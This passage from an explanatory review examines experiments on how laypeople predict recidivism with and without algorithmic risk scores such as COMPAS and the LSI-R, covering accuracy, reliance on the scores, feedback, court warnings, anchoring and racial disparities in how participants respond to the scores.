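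The fuller vignettes contained only facts that the LSI-R counts as relevant to risk, whereas real files and hearings also contain irrelevant and contradictory material. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' attention was still being directed to the relevant facts, and that earlier studies found such structured judgement more accurate than unstructured judgement. The part of the "loaded deck" complaint about distracting material therefore remains untested. The tools' advantage in practice is larger than the one measured here if such material misleads people, and smaller if judges sometimes find something telling that no checklist includes.

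### The original researchers' objections

Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Farid told Scientific American that the new team had taken the feedback "a little too literally". He argued that judges, prosecutors and probation officers build up knowledge of people over years, while workers on Mechanical Turk start with none. On this view, feedback gives laypeople a rough substitute for experience, and removing it makes the comparison unfair to professionals.

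Years on the job would help in the same way only if judges learned the outcomes of their cases, which they rarely do. The outcomes they do learn are also a skewed sample, since people who stay out of trouble have no reason to come back to court, and a judge who learns from the ones who return could overestimate the risk even more. John Monahan, a psychologist at the University of Virginia who has worked with one of the new paper's authors, told the magazine that he could not see how judges in that position would match a statistical tool. Still, the people making this argument about judges tested crowd workers, and neither team deliberately recruited professionals, so Farid could be right about some judges. As a remedy, Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges write down their own estimates of risk and regularly show them the results, which would also test the argument.

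Dressel objected that the tools are not good enough even where they outperform people. She put COMPAS at about 65% accuracy and the LSI-R at about 70%, called this "barely better than human predictions", and said that courts should demand more when someone may spend weeks in jail before trial. Her case on accuracy is even stronger than she made it, because only 29% of people in the midwestern file had a new arrest, so answering "no" for everyone would have been right 71% of the time. But that answer doesn't separate people by risk at all, so accuracy is the wrong measure of whether the LSI-R is useful. In the southwestern file, participants' rankings improved on random order by 8 percentage points and the LSI-R's by 24. "Barely better" fairly describes COMPAS on the original 2018 task, and arguably the LSI-R in the midwestern state, but it does not fit the southwestern results. Even there,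 the LSI-R was not very precise, since it left a quarter of the reoffenders in the "safer" half.

Farid also objected that historical data are full of bias, so replacing people with software does not remove it, and Goel largely agreed. This complicates the finding that feedback helps, because participants who learn from recorded arrests learn partly who reoffends and partly whom the police arrest, and they cannot tell the two apart from the feedback. The objection does not help either side in the argument over who predicts better, because both teams scored people and tools against the same official records.

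## Whether people can judge a score's accuracy and apply it equally by race

Unlike Dressel and Farid or Lin and colleagues, Green and Chen (2019, *Disparate Interactions*) showed some participants a risk score. They expected that people with a score would still predict less accurately than the tool, would be unable to judge their own accuracy or the tool's, and would use the score differently for Black and white defendants.

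### Predictions with and without the score

The cases came from a US Department of Justice dataset on felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large counties. Green and Chen kept the 47,141 Black or white adults whom courts had released before trial, since only released people had the chance to miss court or be arrested again. About 30% did at least one of these, which the researchers counted as a violation.

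They then built their own machine-learning model, which used age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court, but not race or sex. Its AUC was 0.67, about the same as COMPAS's, and its predicted percentages matched actual violation rates about equally well for Black and white defendants.

In June 2018, 554 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed attention and comprehension checks each judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500. Each description gave the five facts the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. A randomly assigned group of 304 participants also saw the tool's estimate, and the other 250 did not. All participants estimated the chance of a violation in steps of ten percentage points. They earned $2, plus up to $2 more for accuracy. The reward for each answer was based on 1 minus the Brier score, so a perfect answer scored 1.

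| | Average reward | False positive rate (cut-off at 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score closed nearly 60% of the gap in reward between unaided participants and the tool, but participants would have done better by copying the score. Of those who saw it, 24% beat the tool on the 25 cases they judged and 64% did worse. The average reward was 0.81 for ten people who said they had followed the score completely, 0.77 for nine who said they had ignored it, and 0.79 for the majority, who combined it with their own judgement.

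Someone could have earned about as much as these participants without reading anything. Answering 50% every time earns 0.75, slightly less than participants earned without the score. Answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than participants earned with the score. A large part of the score's benefit may therefore have come from bringing estimates down to a realistic general level, correcting the same base-rate problem that Lin and colleagues had found.

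### Three standards and six ways of presenting the score

Later that year, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed three standards for people who make predictions with a tool's help:

- *Accuracy*: they should predict more accurately than they would without the tool.
- *Reliability*: they should be able to judge their own accuracy and the tool's, and adjust how much they rely on the tool accordingly.
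- *Fairness*: they should respond to the tool without bias by race, gender or other sensitive attributes.

The accuracy standard is modest, since a person can meet it and still do worse than the tool alone.

Green and Chen ran a larger experiment in March 2019 to see whether a different presentation would help people meet the standards. In the pretrial version, 1,156 participants each judged 40 defendants from a new sample of 300, drawn from the same federal file. In a second version, 732 participants estimated whether loan applicants would default. The researchers built a tool for each version and randomly assigned participants to one of six conditions.

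| Condition | What participants saw | Average reward, pretrial | Average reward, loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | The vignette | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score only | The vignette and the tool's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Default | The same, with the tool's estimate already filled in as the answer | Not significantly different from score only | Not significantly different from score only |
| Explanation | The score and the facts that had raised or lowered it most | Not significantly different from score only | Not significantly different from score only |
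| Update | The vignette first, then the score and a chance to revise | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Feedback | The score, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| *Tool alone* | | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants met the accuracy standard in every condition with a score except the pretrial feedback condition, which brought no significant improvement. Green and Chen calculated that the difference between the best and worst presentations was equivalent to a 3.4% change in the tool's own performance in the pretrial version and a 4.3% change in the loan version.

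The poor result with feedback is surprising, because feedback had helped participants in the study by Lin and colleagues. Pretrial participants who received feedback matched the tool's estimate exactly in 43% of their first answers but only 26% of later ones. They also answered 0% almost twice as often once they had seen an outcome. Outcomes are always yes or no, and many people apparently began to treat their estimates the same way.

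The Brier score penalizes estimates that are too extreme. If a defendant's true risk is 20%, an answer of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for an answer of 20%. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of feedback by yes-or-no accuracy, which ignores how extreme an estimate is. Feedback could therefore improve people's yes-or-no predictions while making their probability estimates worse.

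The Update condition worked best. In the pretrial version, about two-thirds of the improvement was there before participants revised their answers. Their first estimates, made before they saw the score for that case, earned an average of 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw a score. Green and Chen suggest that seeing the tool's estimates for earlier cases trained people to predict later ones. Part of what they learned may have been how low the estimates usually were, since answering 30% for all 300 defendants would have earned 0.78, the same as the Update group.

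### Whether participants knew when they or the tool were right

Green and Chen tested whether people knew how well they had done by asking them at the end to rate their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with each participant's average reward, using a regression that controlled for differences such as age and education. In the first experiment, more confident participants did slightly worse. In the second, more confident participants did not do better in any condition, and they did worse in two of the loan conditions. This may be because confident people give estimates near 0% or 100%, which greatly reduce the reward when they are wrong.

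Participants also rated the tool's accuracy. Each had seen a different set of cases, so the tool had done better for some than for others. In the first experiment, its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91, but participants' accuracy ratings were not significantly related to it. Their ratings of its fairness were also unrelated to the difference between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. The accuracy ratings were no better in the second experiment. In three of the ten combinations of condition and setting, participants rated the tool lower when it had done better.

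Finally, the researchers tested whether people relied on the tool more when its estimates were more accurate. For every answer, they compared the score's influence with the reward that the tool's estimate earned on that case. Participants relied more on better estimates only in the loan version with explanations. In three of the five pretrial conditions, they relied less on better estimates.

Green and Chen consider this a serious problem for courts. In the Loomis case, for example, the Wisconsin court told judges to use discretion in weighing a COMPAS score, which assumes that judges can tell when the score is wrong.

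The results support that worry less than they seem to, because some of these tests were nearly impossible to pass. The same tool made all the estimates within each setting, so whether it did well on one person's 40 cases was largely luck, and outside the Feedback condition nobody in the second experiment learned the outcomes. The reliance test was even harder to pass. A tool estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the defendant commits no violation and 0.51 if the defendant does. To rely on the estimate more in the first case, a participant would need information about the outcome that the tool lacked, but the vignettes added only race and sex to the five facts the tool used. A judge who has read the file and heard the lawyers might have such information. The Feedback condition provides stronger evidence for the worry, because participants there saw every outcome and still could not rate themselves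 or the tool accurately.

Even that result may depend on the kind of answer people give. In the Pennsylvania experiment, Fogliato and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their own accuracy tracked their actual accuracy in the part with feedback, but not in the part without it. The feedback messages were green or red depending on whether the participant's yes-or-no answer was correct. Counting green and red messages is much easier than working out whether 40% was a good estimate for someone who then missed court.

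Participants were better at describing how much they relied on the score. In the first experiment, those who said the score had influenced them more did follow it more closely. This is a pattern across about 300 people, so any one person's account may still be wrong.

### A stronger upward pull for Black defendants

Both groups in the first experiment judged the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could calculate the score's influence without asking anyone to answer twice. For each defendant, they treated the average estimate from participants who didn't see the score as the first estimate, and the average from those who did as the revised one. They left out 112 defendants for whom the score and the average estimate without it differed by less than five points.

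The tool's average influence on participants was 0.61. When its estimate was lower than that of unaided participants, its influence was almost the same for both races (0.61 and 0.60). When its estimate was higher, its influence was about 26% greater for Black defendants than for white defendants (0.68 and 0.54, p = 0.02). Green and Chen call such differences *disparate interactions*.

The difference is small in percentage points. The higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. On a scale with steps of ten points, this 1.2-point gap is equivalent to roughly one participant in eight choosing one step higher. The gap was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the answers for each defendant (p = 0.076), but it was when they counted every participant's answer separately (p = 0.003).

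The paper's summary says that using the tool led to higher predictions for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. But the score did not pull estimates down any further for white defendants. That half of the claim rests on another measure, how often participants' answers differed from the score in front of them:

| Participants with the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
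| Answered higher than the tool | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Gave the tool's estimate | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Answered lower than the tool | 29.2% | 37.2% |

These gaps are clear, but their connection to the score is harder to establish. Suppose someone would have estimated 50% alone, sees a score of 30% and settles on 40%. The table counts this as an answer above the score, even though seeing the score lowered the estimate by ten points. Differences from the score therefore partly reflect the opinions people would have had without it.

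The differences also had no significant link to race once Green and Chen adjusted for the rest of the defendant's record. Participants went above the score more for people who were younger, faced a violent charge, had longer records or had missed court before. The tool had already counted these facts, so participants were counting them twice. Black defendants in the sample had an average of 4.2 prior arrests and white defendants 2.4, so this habit raises estimates more for Black defendants even if the participant pays no attention to race. The stronger upward pull, however, remained linked to race after the same kind of adjustment.

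For both Black and white defendants, seeing the score moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way from the unaided rate to the tool's, so these results don't mean that the score made predictions worse for Black defendants overall. But a large difference between the groups remained. With the score, participants wrongly gave a high estimate to 18.3% of the Black defendants who committed no violation, compared with 9.0% of the white defendants.

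In the second experiment, the upward pull was stronger for Black defendants in all five conditions with a score, significantly so in three. With the score alone, influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a much larger gap than in the first experiment. In the Update condition the gap was 0.07. This time there was also some sign of a stronger downward pull for white defendants, but it was small and significant only in the Update condition, at 0.05.

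The 0.38 gap may partly reflect the choice of defendants. In this sample, 40% of the Black defendants and 21% of the white defendants committed a violation, compared with 31% and 27% in the first sample. The two groups therefore differed more in ways other than race, and the influence figures do not adjust for those differences.

The small gap in the Update condition is also hard to compare with the others, because Green and Chen measured influence there from each participant's own first answer. In the other conditions, they had to measure it from the average answer of people who never saw a score. Their other measure, which they calculated the same way in every condition, also shows a smaller gap in the Update condition than with the score alone. On average, participants went further above the score for Black defendants than for white defendants, by 2.3 points with the score alone and by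 0.6 points in the Update condition.

### Changing only the race

Both of these experiments used real defendants with their real records, so neither varied race by itself. Mallari and colleagues did vary race by itself, but they didn't show participants a risk score. In their last experiment, 800 women and 800 men each judged three versions of 20 profiles, mixed together to look like 60 different people. One version described the person as Black and included a photograph of a Black person, another did the same with a white person, and the third gave no race and showed an "Image Unavailable" icon.

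Participants predicted a new crime for 54.0% of the Black versions and 55.0% of the white versions. The difference is statistically significant, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. The difference came mostly from women, who predicted a new crime for 55.7% of the Black versions and 57.0% of the white ones. Men's predictions did not differ significantly by race.

This fits the team's earlier experiment with photographs, where the drop among women came mainly from predictions about Black defendants (from 63.3% to 59.2%) and hardly at all from predictions about white defendants. Among all participants, this meant fewer false alarms about Black defendants and more missed reoffenders, but accuracy did not change.

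Mallari and colleagues suggest that people overcorrected to avoid showing a common bias. That is plausible, because the survey repeatedly showed people faces of both races, and they may have guessed what it was about. But a one-point effect is weak evidence here, because the results for the versions without race were inconsistent. In the last experiment, people predicted a new crime least often with these versions (53.4%), whereas in the earlier one they predicted it more often with them than with the versions that included race and a photograph. The researchers could not explain the reversal, but suspect the icon or the mixing of versions. If such details matter as much as race does, another layout could produce a different result.

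These findings are compatible with the disparate interactions, because a person could rate Black and white defendants alike without a score and still respond to the score differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen thought that the racial difference might be larger in courts, because judges see a defendant's name and face, while their participants saw race only as a single word. But making race more visible to crowd workers did not lead to harsher predictions for Black defendants. This is weak evidence about judges, because crowd workers may treat the task as a survey about race, and judges do not think of a hearing that way.

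About three-quarters of the participants in the photograph experiments were white, so the results also provide little evidence about whether people judge members of their own racial group more leniently (in-group bias). Biswas and colleagues (2020) examined that question in another crowdsourced study of recidivism predictions.

### Why the Pennsylvania experiment found no racial difference

Fogliato and colleagues looked for disparate interactions in their Pennsylvania data and found no evidence of them. Several differences in design could explain this result.

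The most convincing explanation is the order in which participants made their predictions and saw the score. The influence figures from Pennsylvania come only from participants who answered before seeing the score, as in the Update condition, where Green and Chen had found the smallest gap.

They also used a stricter significance level, 0.001 instead of the usual 0.05. The main influence result in *Disparate Interactions*, with p = 0.02, would not have been significant at that level. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the small upward gap in the Update condition would have been, and the two groups gave similar numbers of revised answers (about 7,400 in the Update condition and 6,800 in Pennsylvania).

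The Pennsylvania tool also used race as an input, because models without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black offenders. Participants inclined to raise their estimate for a Black defendant may have seen a score that was already higher because of race. This would shrink the differences between participants' answers and the score, but it less clearly explains why participants would move toward the score by similar amounts for Black and white defendants.

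Finally, Pennsylvania participants learned the outcomes of 14 cases before they saw any scores, which may have given them a more realistic idea of the risks. Green and Chen's results give little reason to expect feedback to reduce racial differences, since their Feedback condition had some of the largest. But the feedback in that condition continued throughout and pushed people toward extreme answers.

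The effect may also be real but too small to detect reliably, or it may depend on the defendants in the federal file. Both 2019 experiments drew their cases from that file and used nearly the same tool, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

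## Whether people change a first guess after machine advice

Fogliato and colleagues, and Green and Chen in their Update condition, asked participants for a percentage before and after showing them a score. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) used a simpler version with yes-or-no advice and answers. A participant either switches or doesn't, which makes the results easy to report but also easy to misread.

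### The experiment

The researchers drew 50 defendants at random from the 1,000 in Dressel and Farid's study and described them with the same seven facts. They used Prolific, a website similar to Mechanical Turk, to recruit Americans who had reported jury service in their profiles. The main sample was 103 people, 74% of whom confirmed their jury service when asked again.

For each defendant, participants predicted whether the person would commit a crime within two years and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a computer program's estimate of whether the defendant would commit a crime. They were told that the program was similar to the one used by Broward County judges and was right for 68% of defendants. They answered both questions again with their first answer still visible. Everyone earned £2 regardless of accuracy, and nobody learned the outcomes.

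The researchers built the tool by fitting a logistic regression to the Broward County file. They didn't use COMPAS because outsiders can't tell exactly what its scores estimate. The tool was right about 34 of the 50 defendants. It predicted a crime for only 16 of them, although 24 had a new arrest, so in 12 of its 16 mistakes it predicted no crime for someone who was arrested again.

### How often participants switched

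Participants were right 60.2% of the time before the advice and 61.6% after it. They changed 390 of their 5,150 answers, or 7.6%. In 340 cases they switched to the tool's answer, and in the other 50 they dropped an answer that the tool had agreed with.

The 7.6% figure understates how much participants relied on the tool. The first guess already matched the advice in 3,692 cases, so even participants who always followed the tool would have changed only 28% of their answers. In the 1,458 cases where the first guess differed from the advice, participants switched to the tool's answer 23% of the time.

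The same problem affects the paper's claim that advice has a stronger effect when it favours the defendant. Participants changed 8.45% of their answers after the tool predicted no crime and 5.7% after it predicted one. But they had predicted a crime 48% of the time, compared with 32% for the tool, so in most disagreements the participant had predicted a crime and the tool had not. The following breakdown combines the paper's counts and percentages.

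| | Tool predicted a crime | Tool predicted no crime |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,648 | 3,502 |
| First guess disagreed with the tool | 309 (19%) | 1,149 (33%) |
| Switched to the tool's answer | 87 | 253 |
| Switches as a share of disagreements | 28% | 22% |

When the tool disagreed with their first guess, participants were, if anything, more willing to follow it if it predicted a crime than if it didn't. The six-point difference may be chance, because each person gave many answers, and those answers aren't independent. The advice still made the group's predictions more lenient overall, because this tool more often disagreed by predicting no crime.

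Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that participants could sense how reliable the advice was. Participants' final answers differed from the advice more often when the defendant's COMPAS score was near the middle of the range, which the researchers treated as a sign of a difficult case. But this may only be because participants and the tool already agreed on the easy cases.

### Feedback and the order of mistakes

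The researchers next tested whether experience with the tool changed how people used it. They told five new groups of 20 people the true outcome after every case. One group saw the cases in random order. For the other four groups, the first 20 cases contained mostly correct advice, mostly incorrect advice, mostly predictions of a crime, or mostly predictions of no crime.

None of this detectably changed participants' predictions or how often they switched. The paper concludes that people do not need to learn when to trust machine advice, but the results are equally consistent with people failing to learn it. The tool was about eight percentage points more accurate than the participants, or four more correct predictions in 50 cases. Few people would notice that difference while also keeping track of their own mistakes.

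The groups in this experiment were also very small. In the payment experiment described below, which had groups of the same size, the standard error for a change in the switching rate was 1.9 percentage points. The rate would have had to rise or fall by about half for the change to be distinguishable from chance. So this experiment rules out a large effect of feedback or early mistakes, but not a moderate one.

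### Paying for accuracy and paying for agreement

Another five groups of 20 could earn a bonus on each case. The table compares them with the original participants, who had no bonus. The switching rates come from the paper's regression.

| Group | Payment per case | Answers changed after advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | None | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| Correct answers | Gain 20p if right, lose 20p if wrong | 7.4% | 59.6% |
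| Avoid false alarms | Gain 20p if right, lose 50p for a false alarm or 10p for a missed reoffender | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Avoid missed reoffenders | Gain 20p if right, lose 10p for a false alarm or 50p for a missed reoffender | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| Agreement, weak incentive | Gain 10p for agreeing with the tool; for disagreeing, gain 50p if right or lose 20p if wrong | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Agreement, strong incentive | Gain 10p for agreeing with the tool; for disagreeing, gain 20p if right or lose 50p if wrong | 15.5% | 64.5% |

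Only the two groups paid for agreeing with the tool switched significantly more often, but other payments did change first guesses. Compared with people who had no bonus, participants who lost the most money for false alarms initially predicted a crime 6.8 percentage points less often, and those who lost the most for missed reoffenders initially predicted one 10.9 points more often.

The weak incentive had a surprisingly large effect, given that it often rewarded people for ignoring the tool. A participant who disagreed with the advice and saw an even chance of being right could expect to earn 15p on average by keeping the first guess (0.5 × 50p − 0.5 × 20p), compared with a certain 10p for switching. Under the strong incentive, a participant would need to be at least 86% sure to profit from disagreeing, yet the two groups switched about equally often (p = 0.495). People may have preferred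 the certain payment, or taken it as a sign that the researchers wanted them to agree.

Groups that switched their guesses more often were not reliably more accurate. The group with the weak incentive was about as accurate as people with no bonus. The group with the strong incentive did about three points better, mostly because it made fewer false alarms, but that figure is based on 20 people.

### The Wisconsin warning

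With every case, all of these participants read that the tool was right only 68% of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that this could have discouraged people from using the tool's advice, but defend it because Wisconsin judges also receive written warnings about COMPAS, which the state's Supreme Court ordered in the Loomis case. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), the privacy advocacy group EPIC quoted the law professor Danielle Citron, who called the court's faith in secret techniques "unwarranted" because people tend to rely on automated decisions.

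Two of the three researchers, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), then tested the court's remedy in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They gave fifty past cases to 878 Americans with jury experience. Participants estimated the likelihood of a new crime and rated their confidence, and this time they also decided whether to grant bail. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the study, the warnings affected the estimates and confidence ratings but not the bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

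The researchers varied the warning and the task, with much the same result:

- They put the warning into easily accessible language.
- They added information about how inaccurate machine predictions are.
- They showed the prediction immediately, without asking for a decision first.
- They included more defendants who had committed violent crimes, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending.

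So the warning changed how people judged the defendant's risk, as well as what they said about the tool. But a risk estimate can shift without changing a yes-or-no decision. For example, a participant who would release anyone with a risk below 50% makes the same decision at 35% as at 42%.

There may also have been little reliance for the warning to remove. If advice changes only about 8% of answers, as it did in 2019, then even a warning that made everyone ignore the tool would change no more than about 8% of them. The version without a first decision partly answers this objection, because participants there had no earlier answer to defend. (The order in which people answer and see advice matters in other experiments too.)

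Engel and Grgić-Hlača eventually got people to follow the advice less. Feedback combined with payment for accuracy had a small, weakly significant effect on decisions, and adding strong graphical warnings made the effect significant at conventional levels. But participants then resisted the advice more when it was closer to the truth. This may be because warnings matter mainly when the advice differs from a person's own judgment, and in the 2019 experiment the tool was usually right in those cases. The Wisconsin cautions give general reasons for doubting the tool without indicating which scores are wrong, so a judge who took them seriously could easily discount accurate scores.

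This evidence comes from laypeople making hypothetical bail decisions, while the ruling concerns judges at sentencing. A judge may also take a warning from the state's highest court more seriously than a crowd worker takes a paragraph in a survey. The court had reasons for the cautions besides accuracy, since Loomis's appeal was about due process.

### When rare switching counts as underuse

In the 2019 results, the tool was right in about 64% of the cases where it disagreed with a participant's first guess. Testing whether people underuse such tools requires this figure. First guesses were right in about 3,100 of the 5,150 cases and the tool was right in 3,502, about 402 more. Because the answers were yes or no, exactly one side was right in each of the 1,458 disagreements, so the whole difference comes from those cases. The tool was therefore right in about 930 of them and the participants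 in about 528.

Always switching would thus have raised participants' accuracy from 60.2% to 68%, but they gained only 1.4 of those 7.8 points. If accuracy is the goal, they underused the tool. The switching rate alone could not have shown this, because the same rate would have been too high if the tool had been right in only 40% of the disagreements.

Participants were also no better than chance at choosing when to switch. If they had picked their 340 switches to the tool's answer at random from the disagreements, about 217 would have corrected a mistake and 123 would have introduced one, for a gain of 94 correct answers. If they had also picked their 50 switches away from the tool's answer at random, they would have lost about 20. The net gain would have been about 74, close to the actual gain of about 72. This suggests that participants were not keeping their first answers specifically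 in the cases where they knew better. They were told the tool's accuracy but not their own, and anyone who believed their own answers were right three-quarters of the time would have had good reason to keep them.

Whether someone underuses a tool, however, depends on which mistakes they are trying to avoid. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and the tool missed half of the reoffenders. In the group that lost 50p for each missed reoffender, a participant who always followed the advice would have earned a bonus of 34 × 20p − 4 × 10p − 12 × 50p = 40p. The group's actual error rates correspond to about 55p, so these participants did slightly better than they would have by copying the tool, even though they were less accurate than it was. Predicting a crime for everyone would have earned £2.20. In the group that lost most for false alarms, copying the tool would have earned £3.60, compared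 with about £1.00 for the group's actual answers.

Switching rates can also be misleading when researchers compare tools. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) reports later experiments by the same group that varied how closely a machine's errors resembled human errors. Predicting recidivism was one of three tasks, and the figures below combine all three.

| Machine's errors | Switches, all cases | Switches when the advice disagreed |
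|---|---|---|
| Most like human errors | 11% | 43% |
| In between | 14% | 31% |
| Least like human errors | 15% | 26% |

The machines rank in opposite orders in the two columns. People were more willing to accept contradictory advice from a machine that made human-like errors, but it seldom contradicted them. They changed their answers less often when the least human-like machine disagreed with them, but it disagreed about twice as often, so it changed more answers overall. Readers would conclude that people relied more on the least human-like machine if a study reported only the first column, and less if it reported only the second.

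Neither column shows the effect of advice that matches a person's first guess. In the 2019 experiment, participants were about one point more confident, on the seven-point scale, when the tool's prediction matched their first guess. Part of that gap probably existed before they saw the advice, because people are more confident in clear-cut cases and more likely to match the tool. Still, added confidence could matter in court. The judge who sentenced Loomis later explained that he had used the COMPAS score to corroborate his own findings. In an experiment that counts switches, that would be recorded as no reliance, even if the score had made him surer of ruling out probation.

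## Probabilities, yes-or-no answers, order and time per case

Participants who can only give a yes-or-no answer cannot record becoming slightly more or less sure. Fogliato and colleagues collected both percentages and yes-or-no predictions in their Pennsylvania study, and how much people appeared to rely on the tool depended on which kind of answer was used. They also timed every answer and could compare people who saw the score immediately with those who answered before seeing it.

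### Participants against the tool

The Pennsylvania file covers 117,464 people, 42% of whom were arrested again within three years, and the instructions gave participants that rate. The researchers tried four kinds of statistical model, found them about equally accurate, and chose the simplest one whose percentages fitted Black and white offenders equally well.

| Yes-or-no predictions | Predicted rearrest | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
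|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who had seen the score | 58.2% | 57.5% | 50.6% | 31.4% |
| Tool, "yes" above 50% | 29.5% | 66.3% | 18.0% | 54.9% |
| Tool, "yes" as often as participants | 58.2% | About 63% | 47.0% | 23.9% |

Participants did about equally well without the score. They were right 57.7% of the time in the first seven cases with feedback and 57.3% in the next seven. In the later cases, the answers they gave before seeing the score were right 56.7% of the time. Someone who answered "no" for everyone would have been right 58% of the time.

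That comparison makes participants look worse at the task than they were. They predicted far too many rearrests, even though they had read the base rate and seen 14 outcomes. Saying "yes" to a random 58% of these offenders would have been right only 49% of the time, so participants could tell higher-risk people from lower-risk ones to some extent. If the tool predicted rearrest as often as participants did, its accuracy would drop to about 63% (last row of the table, worked out here from its error rates). So roughly four of the nine points between participants and the tool came from predicting too many rearrests, and the other five from choosing the wrong people.

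When participants saw the score, 31% of them were more accurate than the tool. If everyone had had the same true accuracy of 57.5%, about a fifth would still have beaten the tool's 66% by chance over 25 cases. Some of the 31% may therefore have had real skill.

### When "40% likely" means "yes"

Each correct yes-or-no prediction that counted toward the bonus paid 20 cents. Someone who thought a rearrest was 40% likely could expect 8 cents from answering "yes" and 12 cents from answering "no", so participants could expect to earn the most by answering "yes" only when they rated the likelihood above 50%. But they often predicted otherwise, answering "yes" in 26% of the cases they had rated below 50% and "no" in 9% of those they had rated above it.

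| Participant's own estimate | Share predicting rearrest |
|---|---|
| 40–49% | 44.1% |
| Exactly 50% | 76.4% |
| 51–60% | 90.8% |

Only 172 of the 531 participants followed the 50% rule every time, although just over half followed it in at least 90% of their answers.

Fogliato and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Participants may have been bad with numbers or misunderstood the slider. They may have been careless, since the mismatch was more common in the fastest answers. Or they may have considered it worse to miss a reoffender than to raise a false alarm, regardless of how they were paid. This last reason is plausible, but only as a partial explanation. Someone with that concern might say "yes" to everyone above, for example, 30% and "no" to everyone below. Most participants had no fixed cut-off, and would say "yes" to one person at 35% and "no" to another at 45%, for example.

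This matters for experiments that collect only percentages, like the one by Lin and colleagues, who counted every estimate above 50% as a "yes". Fogliato and colleagues converted their own participants' estimates the same way and compared the results with the yes-or-no answers those participants had given. Accuracy was similar (59.2% converted, 57.6% actual), but conversion made participants look more lenient than they were. The false positive rate was 40.8% for the converted answers and 49.2% for the actual ones, while the false negative rate was 40.4% converted and 32.0% actual. If people behave the same way when the outcome is rare, the participants who overpredicted violent arrests in Lin and colleagues' experiment might have raised even more false alarms if they had been asked for a yes or no.

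Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data and concluded that people are better at giving probabilities than at yes-or-no predictions. One of their reasons, that participants scored much higher on the probability task, is weak because nearly everyone would do so under the experiment's pay rules. Answering 42% for every case earns about 76% of the maximum on the probability task, while giving the same yes-or-no answer for every case earns at most 58%. Their other reason is better. With the risk score, participants' probabilities were more accurate than unaided ones, but their yes-or-no predictions were hardly any better.

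### How much people relied on the score

Participants who answered twice gave percentages that were on average 18.8 points away from the tool's before they saw its score and 13.3 points away afterwards. Average influence was 37%, so by this measure people relied on the tool a good deal.

Participants' yes-or-no predictions barely moved toward the tool's, matching them in 61.7% of cases before participants saw the score and in 65.4% afterwards. Participants changed 10.2% of these predictions, but nearly a third of the changes were away from the tool's prediction. When their first prediction disagreed with the tool's, they switched to match it about 18% of the time, compared with 23% in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

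Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed participants a yes-or-no prediction, whereas the Pennsylvania participants saw only a percentage, which the researchers later converted to yes or no using a 50% cutoff. A participant who read "40%" and predicted a rearrest may have thought that the tool agreed. This would help explain why participants changed their answer 49.8% of the time when they had said "no" and the converted prediction was "yes", but only 14.8% of the time when they had said "yes" and the converted prediction was "no".

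Some of the switching also looks like inconsistency. Participants changed a "no" to a "yes" 303 times, and in nearly half of those cases the tool's percentage was lower than their own first estimate.

Participants' own accounts of the tool match neither measure very well. Over three-quarters said they trusted it. Its average influence on them was 42%, but it was still about a quarter for those who didn't report trusting it. Participants also thought they had changed 34% of their yes-or-no predictions after seeing the score, more than three times the real figure.

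The score improved their predictions only a little. Accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, which was not statistically significant, while AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the tool alone. The percentages people gave showed substantial reliance on the tool, but a researcher who had collected only yes-or-no predictions might have concluded that people nearly ignored it.

### Anchoring: changing the score or changing the order

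People's estimates tend to shift toward a number they have already seen, even when it carries no information. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), judges threw rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled low gave five months on average, and those who rolled high gave eight. The dice clearly should not have affected the sentences, but the influence of a risk score is harder to judge, because the score contains some information about the defendant and a sensible person should move toward it to some degree.

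Vaccaro and Waldo (2019), in *The Effects of Mixing Machine Learning and Human Judgment*, tested for anchoring by altering the score. In their first experiment, 225 Mechanical Turk workers judged 40 Broward County defendants. Accuracy was 54.2% without a COMPAS score, 51.0% with one, and 53.5% with a score and a caution, modelled on the Wisconsin court's, about minority defendants. None of these differences was significant, so accuracy alone did not show that the score had an effect.

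The second experiment used the same defendants but showed false scores. One group saw each defendant's real COMPAS score minus three, and the other saw it plus three, within limits of 0 and 10. Participants then gave their own risk scores, which averaged 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores and 5.96 in the group shown raised ones. Vaccaro and Waldo describe the first group's ratings as 42.3% lower, though 3.88 is only about 35% lower than 5.96. They also calculate that participants' ratings differed 57% as much as the displayed scores did.

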